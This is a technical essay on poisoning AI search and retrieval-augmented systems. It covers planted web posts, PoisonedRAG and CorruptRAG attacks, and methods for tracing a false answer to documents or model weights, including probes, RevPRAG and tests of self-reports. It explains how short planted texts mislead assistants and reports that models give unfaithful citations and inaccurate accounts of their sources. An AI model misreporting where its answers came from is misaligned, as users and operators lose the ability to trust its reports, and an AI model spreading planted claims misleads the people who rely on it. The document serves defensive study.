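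*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports a larger test. The researchers invented ten harmless topics, including products, places and foods, and published one post about each on Sohu (a Chinese news portal), CSDN (a Chinese site for programmers) and YouTube. In earlier tests, these sites had been the most effective places to publish. Each post contained distinctive details that they could recognize in an answer. They then asked ten AI search services three questions per topic every day for a week, which gave 210 responses per topic.

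An invented abstract concept appeared in about 35% of its 210 responses, all from six of the ten services. Each service gave 21 responses, so the concept appeared in close to 60% of the responses from those six. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the planted posts most widely, while DeepSeek cited them for none of the ten topics. At least one topic failed on every service, apparently because the services misread its name or rewrote it before searching. They never selected its posts, so this failure doesn't show whether the posts could have changed the answers.

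Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, appears to describe the same experiment. Four tools that search the English-language web cited the invented concept within a week, but the other topics mostly did not appear in answers. This may be partly because two of the three publishing sites are mainly in Chinese.

The live results also use a looser standard than the laboratory ones. A topic counted as a success if even one of its 210 responses cited a planted post or repeated one of its details. A citation doesn't show that the model adopted the claim, since an assistant can cite a page to dismiss it. A 36% citation rate and a 90% attack success rate therefore measure different things, and the gap between them is weak evidence of how much harder the live web is to attack.

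### When few pages compete

Nobody else had written about the best hot-dog eaters in tech journalism. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed essentially no search interest in the subject, which made it easy to dominate. The ten invented topics had no competing pages either. These experiments show that a new page can get into live AI search quickly, but they don't test whether it can beat a correct one.

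After the hoax became known, news outlets published articles explaining it, which then competed with Germain's page. The Donut found Google's AI Overview still repeating the claim on the evening of 23 February, after several of these articles had appeared. On 25 February, a reader of Schneier on Security posted an answer from xAI's Grok that still called Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion but also explained that his article was deliberately fake. The correct pages helped Grok but not Google's AI Overview, though two answers from different days aren't enough to explain the difference.

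In laboratory tests, when Zhang, Chen and colleagues supplied extra documents with the correct answer, PoisonedRAG's success rate with one planted text fell from 69% to 14% on Natural Questions. CorruptRAG's fell much less, from 97% to 80% in its fixed form and from 95% to 81% in its rewritten form. Adding accurate documents gives good protection against a planted document that only states a false answer, but much less against one that also gives a reason to disbelieve the accurate ones.

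Ranking also gives a famous fact some protection, because many pages compete for the top five places. In Zou's experiments the planted texts still won those places, but the retriever ranked texts only by their similarity to the question. Web search engines also use factors such as a site's reputation, which a new page lacks. None of the live tests involved replacing a well-documented fact, so they don't show whether one page could make an assistant misstate the capital of France. A fact about a small-town bridge, with two accurate pages covering it, is closer to the hot-dog case.

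### What the attacker pays, and for what

An attacker needs very little text to poison retrieval. In PoisonedRAG, the false claim in each text was about 30 words long, and GPT-4 produced it in two or three requests on average. Five such texts come to a few hundred tokens, while most of the false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues planted through training took 1 to 5 million tokens. The attacker must also get the texts into the index, which may be as easy as publishing a web page or, for a company's private documents, may require an insider.

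A planted document can change answers quickly, so an attacker soon learns whether it worked. Germain could ask ChatGPT about hot dogs the next day. An attacker whose page failed could rewrite it and try again the same week, without waiting for a new model.

Each planted text mainly affects one question and others close to it. Rewording the question gives the victim only a little protection. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, black-box success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The attack carries over less well to related questions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that a CorruptRAG text in its fixed form can make a system give the wrong century when asked what century it is, yet leave it answering correctly when asked whether we live in that century. An assistant might similarly say that the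 bridge opened in 1931 but give its correct age, because a different page ranked first for the second question. A planted text can also be retrieved for questions the attacker didn't target. One that Zou and colleagues wrote about the number of Death Stars in *Star Wars* was retrieved for a question about a *Star Wars* television series.

The number of documents an attacker needs therefore grows with the number of questions. At one to ten documents each, misleading people on 1,000 unrelated subjects would take 1,000 to 10,000 documents, and every one would have to rank high enough to be retrieved. A state propaganda network could publish that many, but few individuals could keep it up. The documents also have to keep ranking. If the town archive publishes a page that matches the question better, or the operator removes the planted one, the next visitor may be told 1913.

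## When an answer counts as coming from weights or from documents

When an assistant wrongly answers 1931, the operator may find a page giving that date among the passages it retrieved. That doesn't prove the page caused the answer. If training had already put 1931 into the weights, the assistant might have given the same date without the page. To find the source, the operator has to ask what the system would have answered with different documents and the same weights, and with the same documents and different weights.

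### A causal definition

Let *R*(*w*, *d*) be the share of runs in which a system with weights *w* and documents *d* answers 1931. Let *w*₀ be weights without the planted claim and *d*₀ documents without it. Then

effect of the documents = *R*(*w*, *d*) − *R*(*w*, *d*₀)

effect of the weights = *R*(*w*, *d*) − *R*(*w*₀, *d*)

The documents are a source of the false answer if changing only the documents lowers the rate at which the system gives that answer. The same test applies to the weights, and both can be sources of the same answer.

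Each effect depends on what the operator compares against. *d*₀ could be an empty context, unrelated passages or a page that gives 1913, and the model may answer differently with each. The ideal *w*₀ would be the same model trained without the planted claim. Training one is too expensive for most operators, so they have to use an earlier checkpoint or a different model instead.

### Support and citation are different questions

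A document supports an answer if it states or implies the answer, and a system cites a document by linking to it. Neither support nor citation shows that the document caused the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. If a model asked for the capital of Germany produces "Berlin" from its weights and then cites a page that agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful. In the paper's experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

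Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage. They took a cited sentence from a model's answer, copied four of its words into a retrieved passage it had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions and 2.9% on a set of questions answered from web pages. A link under the answer "1931" is therefore a reason to test the linked page, but it doesn't prove that the date came from there.

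### The tests, in order

The operator should begin by saving the model's full input: the retrieved passages in their original order, the standing instructions, the conversation and any stored notes. Search indexes change, so the same question may retrieve different pages a week later. With a saved copy, the operator can change one part of the input at a time. The operator should also log whether the assistant ran a search.

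The next test is to ask the question closed-book, with retrieval off and no documents supplied. If most runs return 1931, the weights are enough to produce it. A different answer is weaker evidence that the weights played no part. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) ran a closed-book check on 1,386 questions and found that a small model recalled neither of two competing answers for 1,131 of them, but it treats this as a rough measure of recall, "not proof of absent knowledge". *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) notes that models may also answer "Unknown" when they have no evidence. Such a model might still favour 1931 once it has a passage to read.

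The operator then removes passages from the saved text, first one at a time and then every passage that makes the claim. Deleting a page from the live index is a slightly different test, because the next passage in the ranking takes its place. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) remove the passages that their tracing method, RAGForensics, identifies as poisoned, then rerun the question. If the same wrong answer returns, they conclude that an attack did not cause it. That conclusion is reasonable if the attacker poisoned only the documents, but wrong if the attacker also poisoned the weights.

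Removing the planted passage also shortens the context, which can change an answer by itself. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave models questions that depended on facts the models had already recalled correctly when asked about them alone. With added context, even irrelevant context, the models often stopped using those facts, in more than 60% of cases for scientific knowledge. The operator should therefore swap the planted passage for a neutral one of similar length, such as a page about the town's library. If 1931 disappears from the answer after the swap, the planted passage's content affected the answer, not just the presence of text.

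Swapping in a true passage shows whether the documents can control the answer. If a page with 1913 changes the answer to 1913, they can, but the weights may still favour 1931 when no such page is retrieved. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) uses matched changes to documents to measure a model's accuracy on the supplied text separately from how it responds when the key evidence changes. The operator should record full answers in all these tests, because a model may answer 1931 less often without answering 1913 more often. In one of Cheng's experiments, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" for 24% of questions without context and 63% when it had a related passage with only part of the information it needed.

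To test the weights, the operator gives the same saved text to an earlier checkpoint. If only the newer model answers 1931, something in the newer weights contributed to that answer. An unrelated model is a worse comparison, because models differ in how readily they follow a document, and the other model may have trained on the same false page.

Finally, each condition needs enough runs to measure a rate. The standard error of a rate *R* from *n* independent runs is √(*R*(1 − *R*)/*n*). For a rate of 0.30 and 100 runs this is about 0.046, so the true rate probably lies between 0.21 and 0.39. If 1931 never appears in 20 closed-book runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14. Single answers are especially unreliable when the training data contained both dates, since *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) notes that such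 contradictions can make a model's answers unstable. If the software always picks the most probable token, repeating the question in identical wording adds no information, so the operator should vary the wording instead.

Every changed condition also needs an unchanged control. In one version of their experiment, Khan and Bhuyan pasted words into a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage in 100% of cases without the pasted words and in 79–90% of cases with them. Without the control, the 79–90% rate would look like a strong effect of the pasted words.

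| Test and result | What it proves | With only a chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Saved text contains 1931 | The model could have read the claim | Partly: links may be visible, but rarely the exact passages |
| Closed-book answer is usually 1931 | The weights are enough to produce it | Only if the user can switch off search and memory |
| 1931 disappears when the passages that make the claim do | Those passages contributed | Only on pasted copies, with search off |
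| 1931 remains after their removal | Those passages were not necessary | Only on pasted copies, with search off |
| 1931 disappears after a neutral swap | The planted text mattered, not just the presence of text | Only on pasted copies, with search off |
| A clean model also gives 1931 with the same text | The documents are enough to produce it | Yes, by pasting the text into another assistant |

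Even when an outsider can run a test, the results are less certain. A passage pasted into a message may affect the model differently from one that arrives as a search result, and the outsider can't see the operator's standing instructions. An older version of the model may also no longer be available.

### When the closed-book answer fails to predict the real one

A model that answers 1913 without documents may still repeat 1931 when a page says so, as Pham and Tran's altered contexts showed. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each of five models first answered without context, then saw one confident sentence that gave a different, wrong answer, such as another director's name. The table gives the share of questions on which the model adopted the wrong answer. The last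 column covers only 100 of the questions.

| Model | Sentence shown alone | Sentence shown after the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge, with the sentence in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

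When the sentence was shown alone, the closed-book answer had almost no predictive value for four of the five models. That answer mattered more when the model had already stated it in the conversation, particularly for well-known subjects. In that condition, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer for 94.6% of obscure subjects (a small-town bridge would count as one) and 71.0% of famous ones.

The last column also shows why telling an assistant to use its own knowledge doesn't replace a closed-book test. With the false sentence still in its context, DeepSeek followed it more than two-thirds of the time. An outsider who relied on that instruction might blame the weights for a date that came from a document.

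Earlier studies seem to disagree about how often models keep their own answer when a document contradicts it. Jeripity Venkata points to a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues in which models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, models followed the document about 96% of the time. The first study replaced a name in an existing passage, which left other details that didn't fit the new name. The second used fluent passages written to support the false answer. That difference could plausibly explain the gap, but Jeripity Venkata didn't test this by varying the quality of the passages.

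Real documents can have the same effect without an attacker. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official medical, legal, software or platform guidance had changed. They took questions a model answered correctly without retrieval and supplied one outdated document. With neutral wording, 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. An instruction to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. Of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers, 74 were no longer correct. In the matching test with up-to-date documents, open models followed the document 97–100% of the time.

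The standing instructions can therefore change the result as much as the choice of model does, and an operator who drops them during testing may be studying a different system. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) measures the share of correct no-context answers that become wrong with retrieval, and finds that this share is far higher for some models than for others.

### Four rates instead of one verdict

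Because the weights influence how a model responds to documents, the most informative experiment tests every combination. These rates of answering 1931 are invented for illustration:

| | Clean documents | Planted page |
|---|---|---|
| Clean weights | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Poisoned weights | 0.30 | 0.92 |

How much of the increase from 0.02 to 0.92 belongs to each route? The answer depends on the order. If the poisoned weights come first, they add 0.28 and the page then adds 0.62. If the page comes first, it adds 0.53 and the weights then add 0.37. Averaging over the two orders gives

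weights: (0.28 + 0.37) / 2 = 0.325

documents: (0.53 + 0.62) / 2 = 0.575

The two shares add up to 0.90, the whole increase. This average is a simple case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses it to divide the value of a summary among its source documents. The rule distributes the full amount, gives equal shares to equal contributors and gives nothing to a contributor that never changes the result.

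The interaction measures how far the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones:

0.92 − 0.30 − 0.55 + 0.02 = 0.09

If poisoning never prevents a false answer, the interaction of 0.09 is the share of runs that needed both kinds of poisoning to produce a false answer, minus the share in which either kind alone would have been enough. The interaction can therefore be small even when both types of run are common.

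The shares don't give the probability that a particular answer came from one route. An operator deciding what to fix first is better guided by how much each repair would lower the rate than by the shares. Deleting the page alone would lower the rate from 0.92 to 0.30, and cleaning the weights alone would lower it to 0.55.

### When either route would have been enough

Suppose the false-answer rate is 0.02 when neither the weights nor the documents are poisoned, and 0.95 when either or both are. If both are poisoned, deleting only the planted page or cleaning only the weights leaves the rate at 0.95, because either one is enough to produce the false date, 1931. Philosophers call this overdetermination. An operator who relied on these two separate tests would wrongly conclude that neither the page nor the weights caused the false answer.

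The averaging rule handles this better because it also counts what each route adds when the other is clean, and it assigns 0.465 to each. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with three AI agents that give identical answers. Removing any one makes no difference, though equal credit would be reasonable. The causal definition must therefore also count a route as a source if it can produce the false answer when the other route is clean.

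Copies of a claim within the documents cause the same problem. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave four models sets of six pages in which the same fact appeared more than once. For the questions each model answered correctly, they covered the location that a benchmark listed as the source, and 76–94% of the answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had identified, only 20–53% did. For 41–56% of the answers, covering the listed location had no effect but covering all the copies did. An operator who removes one page and still gets 1931 should look for other copies before blaming the weights.

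Finding the copies takes some care because a search can also return many pages without one. In Yuan's tests, a search for matching numbers and phrases found 88% of the pages with copies, but only a quarter of the pages it returned contained one. Searching the index for "1931" would likewise return pages about other events that year.

Even a complete removal test can't show which copy the model used, or whether it used a page or its weights when both give 1931. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on internal activations to distinguish the two sources, but they built their examples from cases where the context contradicted the model's own answer. The distinction matters less for repair, because the operator has to fix both the page and the weights.

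### Sources that don't fit neatly

Training can teach a model to favour one outlet without teaching it any false date. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on conflicting descriptions from two invented news sources, and the models learned to give the answer from the source that had been more reliable in training. Suppose someone trains a model to favour a particular website, then publishes the false date there. The four rates might be 0.02 with neither change, 0.02 with the altered weights alone, 0.25 with the page alone and 0.90 with both.

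A closed-book test would find nothing. Yet the averaging rule gives the weights 0.325, the same as in the earlier example, where the weights could produce the date on their own. The two cases differ in the interaction, which is 0.65 here and 0.09 in the earlier example. The claim came from the document, and the model's tendency to accept it came from the weights. The operator can test for this by changing the outlet's name and leaving the rest of the text the same.

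A preference for some outlets is weak evidence of tampering, because ordinary models have such preferences too. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and things. Eleven of them preferred both government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media users. Showing the less trusted claim twice reversed the preference, even when both copies came from the same social media user. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that all 12 models tested favoured some sources and avoided others in realistic searches. Asking a model not to be biased may not help, since *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that this did little and sometimes strengthened the preference.

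The retriever has its own weights, separate from the answering model's, and further training can change which pages it ranks highly. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that fine-tuning on one dataset often reversed a retriever's preference between human-written and AI-generated text. An attacker could similarly train a retriever to rank the false page about the bridge above the archive's page. The answering model would be unpoisoned, and the false date would reach it through a document. Searching the same index with a different retriever would expose the fault, but retraining the answering model would not fix it.

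An agent that keeps notes can carry a false date from one conversation to another. It might read the planted page on Monday, save "bridge opened in 1931", and answer from that note on Friday, after the operator has deleted the page. The answer still comes from a document, because the note is part of the context. But it can look like a weight problem, because the agent repeats the false date even with search switched off. A closed-book test therefore has to clear saved notes as well as disable search.

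In the last case, a model reads a correct page and still answers 1931. If nothing in the context mentions that year, and a clean model answers 1913 from the same text, the weights are the likely source. The source is harder to identify if the page says that the bridge "opened in 1913 and was widened in 1931". *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) found that models kept their own wrong answer more often when it also appeared somewhere in the context, even if the researchers had added it after the words "Unrelated text". The operator can delete the clause about the widening and ask again. If the answer changes to 1913, the clause contributed to the false answer even though the page was correct.

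## Signs of the source inside the model and in its own account

Removal tests take many runs, and they can't show which source the model used when a planted page and the weights both give 1931. The model's activations might help, because copying a date from a passage and recalling one from the weights may produce different patterns. The operator can also ask the assistant where its answer came from.

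### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a formula that turns activations into a probability. To train one, a researcher needs many prompts for which the source of the answer is already known. The researcher runs the model on each prompt and saves the activations at a chosen layer and token as a list of numbers, *h*. The probe then computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* is another list of the same length, *b* is a single number, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here *p* is the probability that the answer came from the weights. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for answers from the weights and close to 0 for answers from the context. The language model itself doesn't change.

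This example uses an activation with two numbers, although real activations contain thousands. If *h* = (2, −1), *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and *p* is 0.82, so the probe classifies the answer as coming from the model's weights.

### Labels from conflicts

To get labelled examples, Tighidet and colleagues asked four models, with 1.3 billion to 8 billion weights, for simple facts and recorded the answers, right or wrong. They then repeated each question after a statement that contradicted the model's answer, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan." For these statements they chose false answers to which the model had given a very low probability, so that it would hardly ever produce them from its weights. They counted an answer as coming from the context if it matched the statement, and as coming from the weights if it matched the model's earlier answer.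 They discarded all other answers.

They trained the probe on some kinds of fact and tested it on others. In Pythia-1.4B, it was right up to 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That result came from a middle layer, at the words of the question that state the relation ("is a citizen of"). As a control, they trained a probe on the prompt's first token, which comes before the contradiction, and it did no better than guessing.

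Every example in this design contains a conflict between the model's weights and the retrieved text, so the probe may have learned to detect which of the two determines the answer when they differ. Many real cases have no such conflict. The weights may contain no answer about the bridge, or they may already contain 1931, the same answer as the planted page.

### One source at a time

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided conflicts by making only one source available for each answer. To build their dataset, AttriWiki, they took names from Wikipedia passages and asked a model for each name in three ways, without showing it the passage. They counted a name as known if any attempt succeeded.

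If the model could produce the name from its weights, they had GPT-4o-mini delete every mention of it from the passage, so that the model had to do so. If it couldn't, they left the name in and deleted a different one, so that a missing name wouldn't reveal the label. Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence that the name would complete. This produced 24,000–27,000 examples for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

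The table gives the results for a linear probe that blends the activations of all layers. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The probe used activations from the first token of the answer in every row except the first.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New AttriWiki examples, at the last token of the name | 0.94–0.96 macro-F1 |
| New AttriWiki examples, at the first token of the answer | 0.91–0.92 macro-F1 |
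| Two other question sets, SQuAD and WebQuestions | 0.92–0.99 accuracy |
| Known facts with an irrelevant passage | 92% labelled as coming from the weights |
| Irrelevant passage that happens to contain the answer | Score of 0.724 |
| Conflicts of the kind Tighidet and colleagues used | 0.77–0.81 macro-F1 |

The transfer to other question sets is less impressive than it looks, because a probe could have scored well just by detecting whether a passage was present. SQuAD questions came with a passage that contained the answer, and WebQuestions came with no passage. But when the passages were irrelevant, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to the weights, so it probably wasn't just detecting a passage.

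Brink and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text of the passages alone, without the model's activations. These scored 0.65–0.67, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, so the wording alone partly reveals the label. Passages about facts the models knew used broad terms such as "countries" and "nationalities", while the others used more specific phrases such as "born in". Some of the probe's 0.96 may therefore come from the subject matter rather than the source of the answer.

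The gap between 0.67 and 0.96 shows that the activations contain information these text classifiers missed, but that information need not be about the answer's source. In AttriWiki, the model always recalls familiar names and always reads unfamiliar ones, so a probe could succeed by measuring familiarity alone. Brink and colleagues tested this by giving models a relevant passage for facts they already knew. The probe attributed 87.1% of those answers to the context, so it measured more than familiarity, but the test could not confirm which source the model had used. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) shows why such checks matter. Its probes separated three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format explained the whole result.

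The last two rows of the table are closest to a poisoning case. The AttriWiki probe outperformed the probe by Tighidet and colleagues on their kind of test, where theirs scored 0.64–0.76, but it did much worse there than on AttriWiki. It would have the same difficulty with a planted page that contradicts what the model learned in training. An unrelated page can also mislead it. If the search also returns a page about a school that opened in 1931, the probe is more likely to attribute the bridge's date to the context even when the date came from the weights. AttriWiki leaves out dates and numbers, so scores on it may not hold for an answer such as 1931.

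### When the page was in the training data

If the false page entered both the training data and the search index, an operator would want to know whether the model had already learned from it. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations with and without a document in the context, then trained a classifier on the difference to tell whether the document had been in the training data.

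The tests used Wikipedia passages and nine versions of open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training passage above a random new one, was 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based on how predictable the text was to the model. But the training passages dated from before March 2017 and the new ones from after February 2018, so the classifier may have picked up differences between older and newer text. The signal also collapsed on another benchmark, MIMIR.

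Yu and colleagues stress that the method doesn't identify the source of any single answer. A model may have trained on a page about the bridge and still take the date from the copy of that page in its context.

### Planted claims and honest ones

Even a perfect source probe would give the archive's 1913 and the attacker's 1931 the same label if both came from retrieved pages. It also couldn't distinguish a date that an attacker planted in the training data from one that a careless historian got wrong. An operator can use the label to decide whether to search the index or the training data first, but it doesn't show that anyone planted the date.

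In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) tried to detect poisoning itself. They collected activations from all layers at the last token of the input, just before the model began to answer. They did this for cases where the model retrieved accurate text and answered correctly, and for cases where it retrieved poisoned text and gave the attacker's answer. They trained a neural network to place similar cases close together, then gave each new case the label of its nearest neighbour among 100 labelled examples.

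Across five models and three question sets, RevPRAG caught 97.0–99.9% of poisoned answers. The paper describes the false positive rate as close to 1% in nearly all cases, but individual results range from 0.1% to 7.0%, with the highest rates for two Llama 2 models on HotpotQA. Detection worked about as well when only one of the five retrieved texts was false.

With Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, RevPRAG caught 97.3% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 1.7% of correct ones. At those rates, if 10 of an assistant's 10,000 answers were poisoned and the rest were correct, RevPRAG would catch about 10 and raise about 170 false alarms.

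Much of the signal in the activations may come from the poisoned text itself, perhaps partly from its style. Tan and colleagues also tested a classifier based on RoBERTa, a smaller language model that reads the retrieved documents without access to the answering model's activations. On the same question set, it caught 95.6% of poisoned answers with 1.8% false positives, almost as good as RevPRAG.

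RevPRAG's two groups leave out several cases an operator will meet. In one, the model gets clean documents but answers 1931 because its weights are poisoned. In another, it repeats an honest mistake from a local newspaper. RevPRAG would still have to label each as poisoned or correct, and Tan and colleagues didn't test which label it would give.

All these methods need access to activations, which users of a commercial assistant don't have. Researchers have tested them almost entirely on open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and a probe trained on one model doesn't work on another. Brink and colleagues note that even retraining the same model often requires training a new probe.

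### Asking the assistant where it got the answer

A user without access to the model's internals can still ask the model whether 1931 came from a document or from its own knowledge. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the reply depends on a fresh look at the document, on a comparison of the answer with the model's own knowledge, or on something left over from when the model produced the answer.

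Their experiments change the model's key-value cache, which saves the model from processing the whole conversation again for every new token. For each token, the cache holds two lists of numbers at every layer, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, the match between that token and each stored key determines how much of the corresponding value it uses. The stored numbers also depend on the preceding text, so the cached state of "What is the capital of France?" varies with the document that came before the question.

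In each run, a model read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question and then reported its source as "context" or "knowledge". The researchers had told it to follow a relevant document even when the document contradicted what it knew. After "The capital of France is Tokyo", it answered Tokyo and reported context. After a sentence about Canada's capital, it answered Paris and reported knowledge. Between the answer and the question about its source, the researchers edited the cache. The results were the same for all four models, two OLMo and two Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion weights:

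| Edit to the cache after the answer | Reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove the false document | 0% |
| Replace the false document with an irrelevant one | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one that states the answer | 0% |
| Replace the cached question and answer with those from a run that reported the other source | 100% |
| Replace them with those from a run of the same kind | 0% |

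The two runs in each transplant had the same question and answer, such as "Paris", but different documents. A transplant could make a model that had answered from its weights report context as its source, even though its own document still did not mention France. The model could detect the document edits, since it could quote the replacement in every eligible run. On longer Wikipedia paragraphs, document edits left 98.4–100% of reports unchanged, and transplants changed 97.2–100%.

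These percentages cover only eligible runs, in which both the answer and the unedited report matched what Afendulev and colleagues expected for that type of document. Every edit therefore had a known starting point, and they could attribute any change to the edit. The filter kept 92–100% of runs in most conditions and 81–82% for one type of document with the smaller OLMo model, mainly because that model sometimes refused to answer.

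The experiment shows what the model's report depends on, but not whether the report is accurate. The filter removed runs with an unexpected report before the test began. The expected label is also sometimes an assumption. When the document correctly says that Paris is the capital of France, the researchers expected "context", but the model could have taken Paris from its weights. Afendulev and colleagues leave open the possibility that the cached state records only that a supporting document was available.

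An operator also can't repeat the document test just by deleting a page from a saved conversation and resubmitting the rest. The model would process the question and answer without the page and build a new cache, which might produce a different report.

### How often self-reports are right

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) checked models' self-reports against a removal test. They gave models questions with a user's suggested answer and asked the models to name any information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. When a model had given the suggested answer, the suggestion counted as influential if the model repeated that answer in at most one of the four runs, and as not influential if it did so in at least three.

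The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model acknowledged and the share of other suggestions that it correctly left out. Eleven leading commercial and open models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where random guessing scores 0.50. Nine of them acknowledged only 1–31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55%, but it also acknowledged 23% of suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of influential suggestions and 65% of the others, so its reports were almost no help in identifying what had affected the answer.

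These figures are for user suggestions, and models may report their use of retrieved pages more reliably. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the models' own answers, after correcting each answer's final statement about sources to match the removal test. This raised the reports' balanced accuracy from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training on user suggestions alone made reports about other kinds of information worse, so a developer would need to include retrieved passages in the training data. If an ordinary assistant says "I found this on a web page", that statement, like a citation, is only a reason to test whether the page produced the answer.

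### Reading unspoken words with the Jacobian lens

A model that repeats a false statement from its prompt may also have internal activity associated with words such as "false" or "wrong", even if it never writes them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to find such words. It refines the logit lens, which works poorly when a middle layer encodes information differently from the last layer. The Jacobian lens first translates between the two encodings.

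To build the translation, the researcher measures how a small change to the activation *h* at layer ℓ and token *t* would change the final layer's activation at the same token and later ones, *t*′. For each pair of tokens, these effects form a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. The lens uses their average over many tokens and prompts:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

The averaging matters because a single prompt would mix the activation's general tendency to produce a word with its particular use in that text. To read a new activation, the researcher applies the average matrix and then the model's usual final steps:

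lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*_ℓ*h*_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the numbers, *W*_U converts them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. In one example, the lens showed words related to prompt injection while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results. The method is approximate, and its basic version can find only concepts that fit in a single token.

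Sutradhar and Roger got their counts of falsity words in Qwen3-8B from this lens. They put a fact in a labelled block of the system prompt and, at each layer, counted how many of the top ten tokens were on a list of English and Chinese words for falsehood. The table gives the average count over layers 16–28, just after the model had read the fact:

| Model and fact | Falsity words in the top ten |
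|---|---|
| Original model, true fact in the prompt | 0.007 |
| Original model, false fact in the prompt | 0.534 |
| SDF model, its own implanted fact in the prompt | 0.006 |
| SDF model, a false fact implanted in another model | 0.324 |

The SDF model's count for its own false fact was as low as the original model's count for a true one. The original model's answers also tended to identify where a claim came from. In one test with 80 false facts, 30% of its answers followed the false fact, but only 8% of all its answers did so without citing the prompt. Roughly three-quarters of the answers that followed a false fact therefore cited the prompt.

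If an assistant says that the prompt gave 1931 and the lens shows words such as "incorrect", the date probably came from the context. If neither happens, the weights are a more likely source. But the falsity count presumably depends on the model having learned something that contradicts the claim. A model that never learned the bridge's opening year may show no falsity words when it reads 1931 in a planted page, so when the subject is obscure, a low count is weak evidence that the date came from the weights.

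### When prompt facts look like implanted ones

Sutradhar and Roger also showed that training can remove both signs. Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for each set of facts, so they wanted a single model that would treat any fact in the labelled block as true. They generated documents about thousands of false facts, placed each document after a prompt block that stated its fact, and trained Qwen3-8B on the result. They also included true facts and ordinary instructions so that the model would behave normally when the block was empty or irrelevant. They call this method prompt-conditioned SDF.

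The researchers then tested the model on false facts that had never appeared in its training. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The paper defines the belief rate to exclude answers that cite the prompt as their source, but an appendix gives about 0.54 after 100 facts for answers that don't cite it, so the 0.65 and 0.86 may include some that do.

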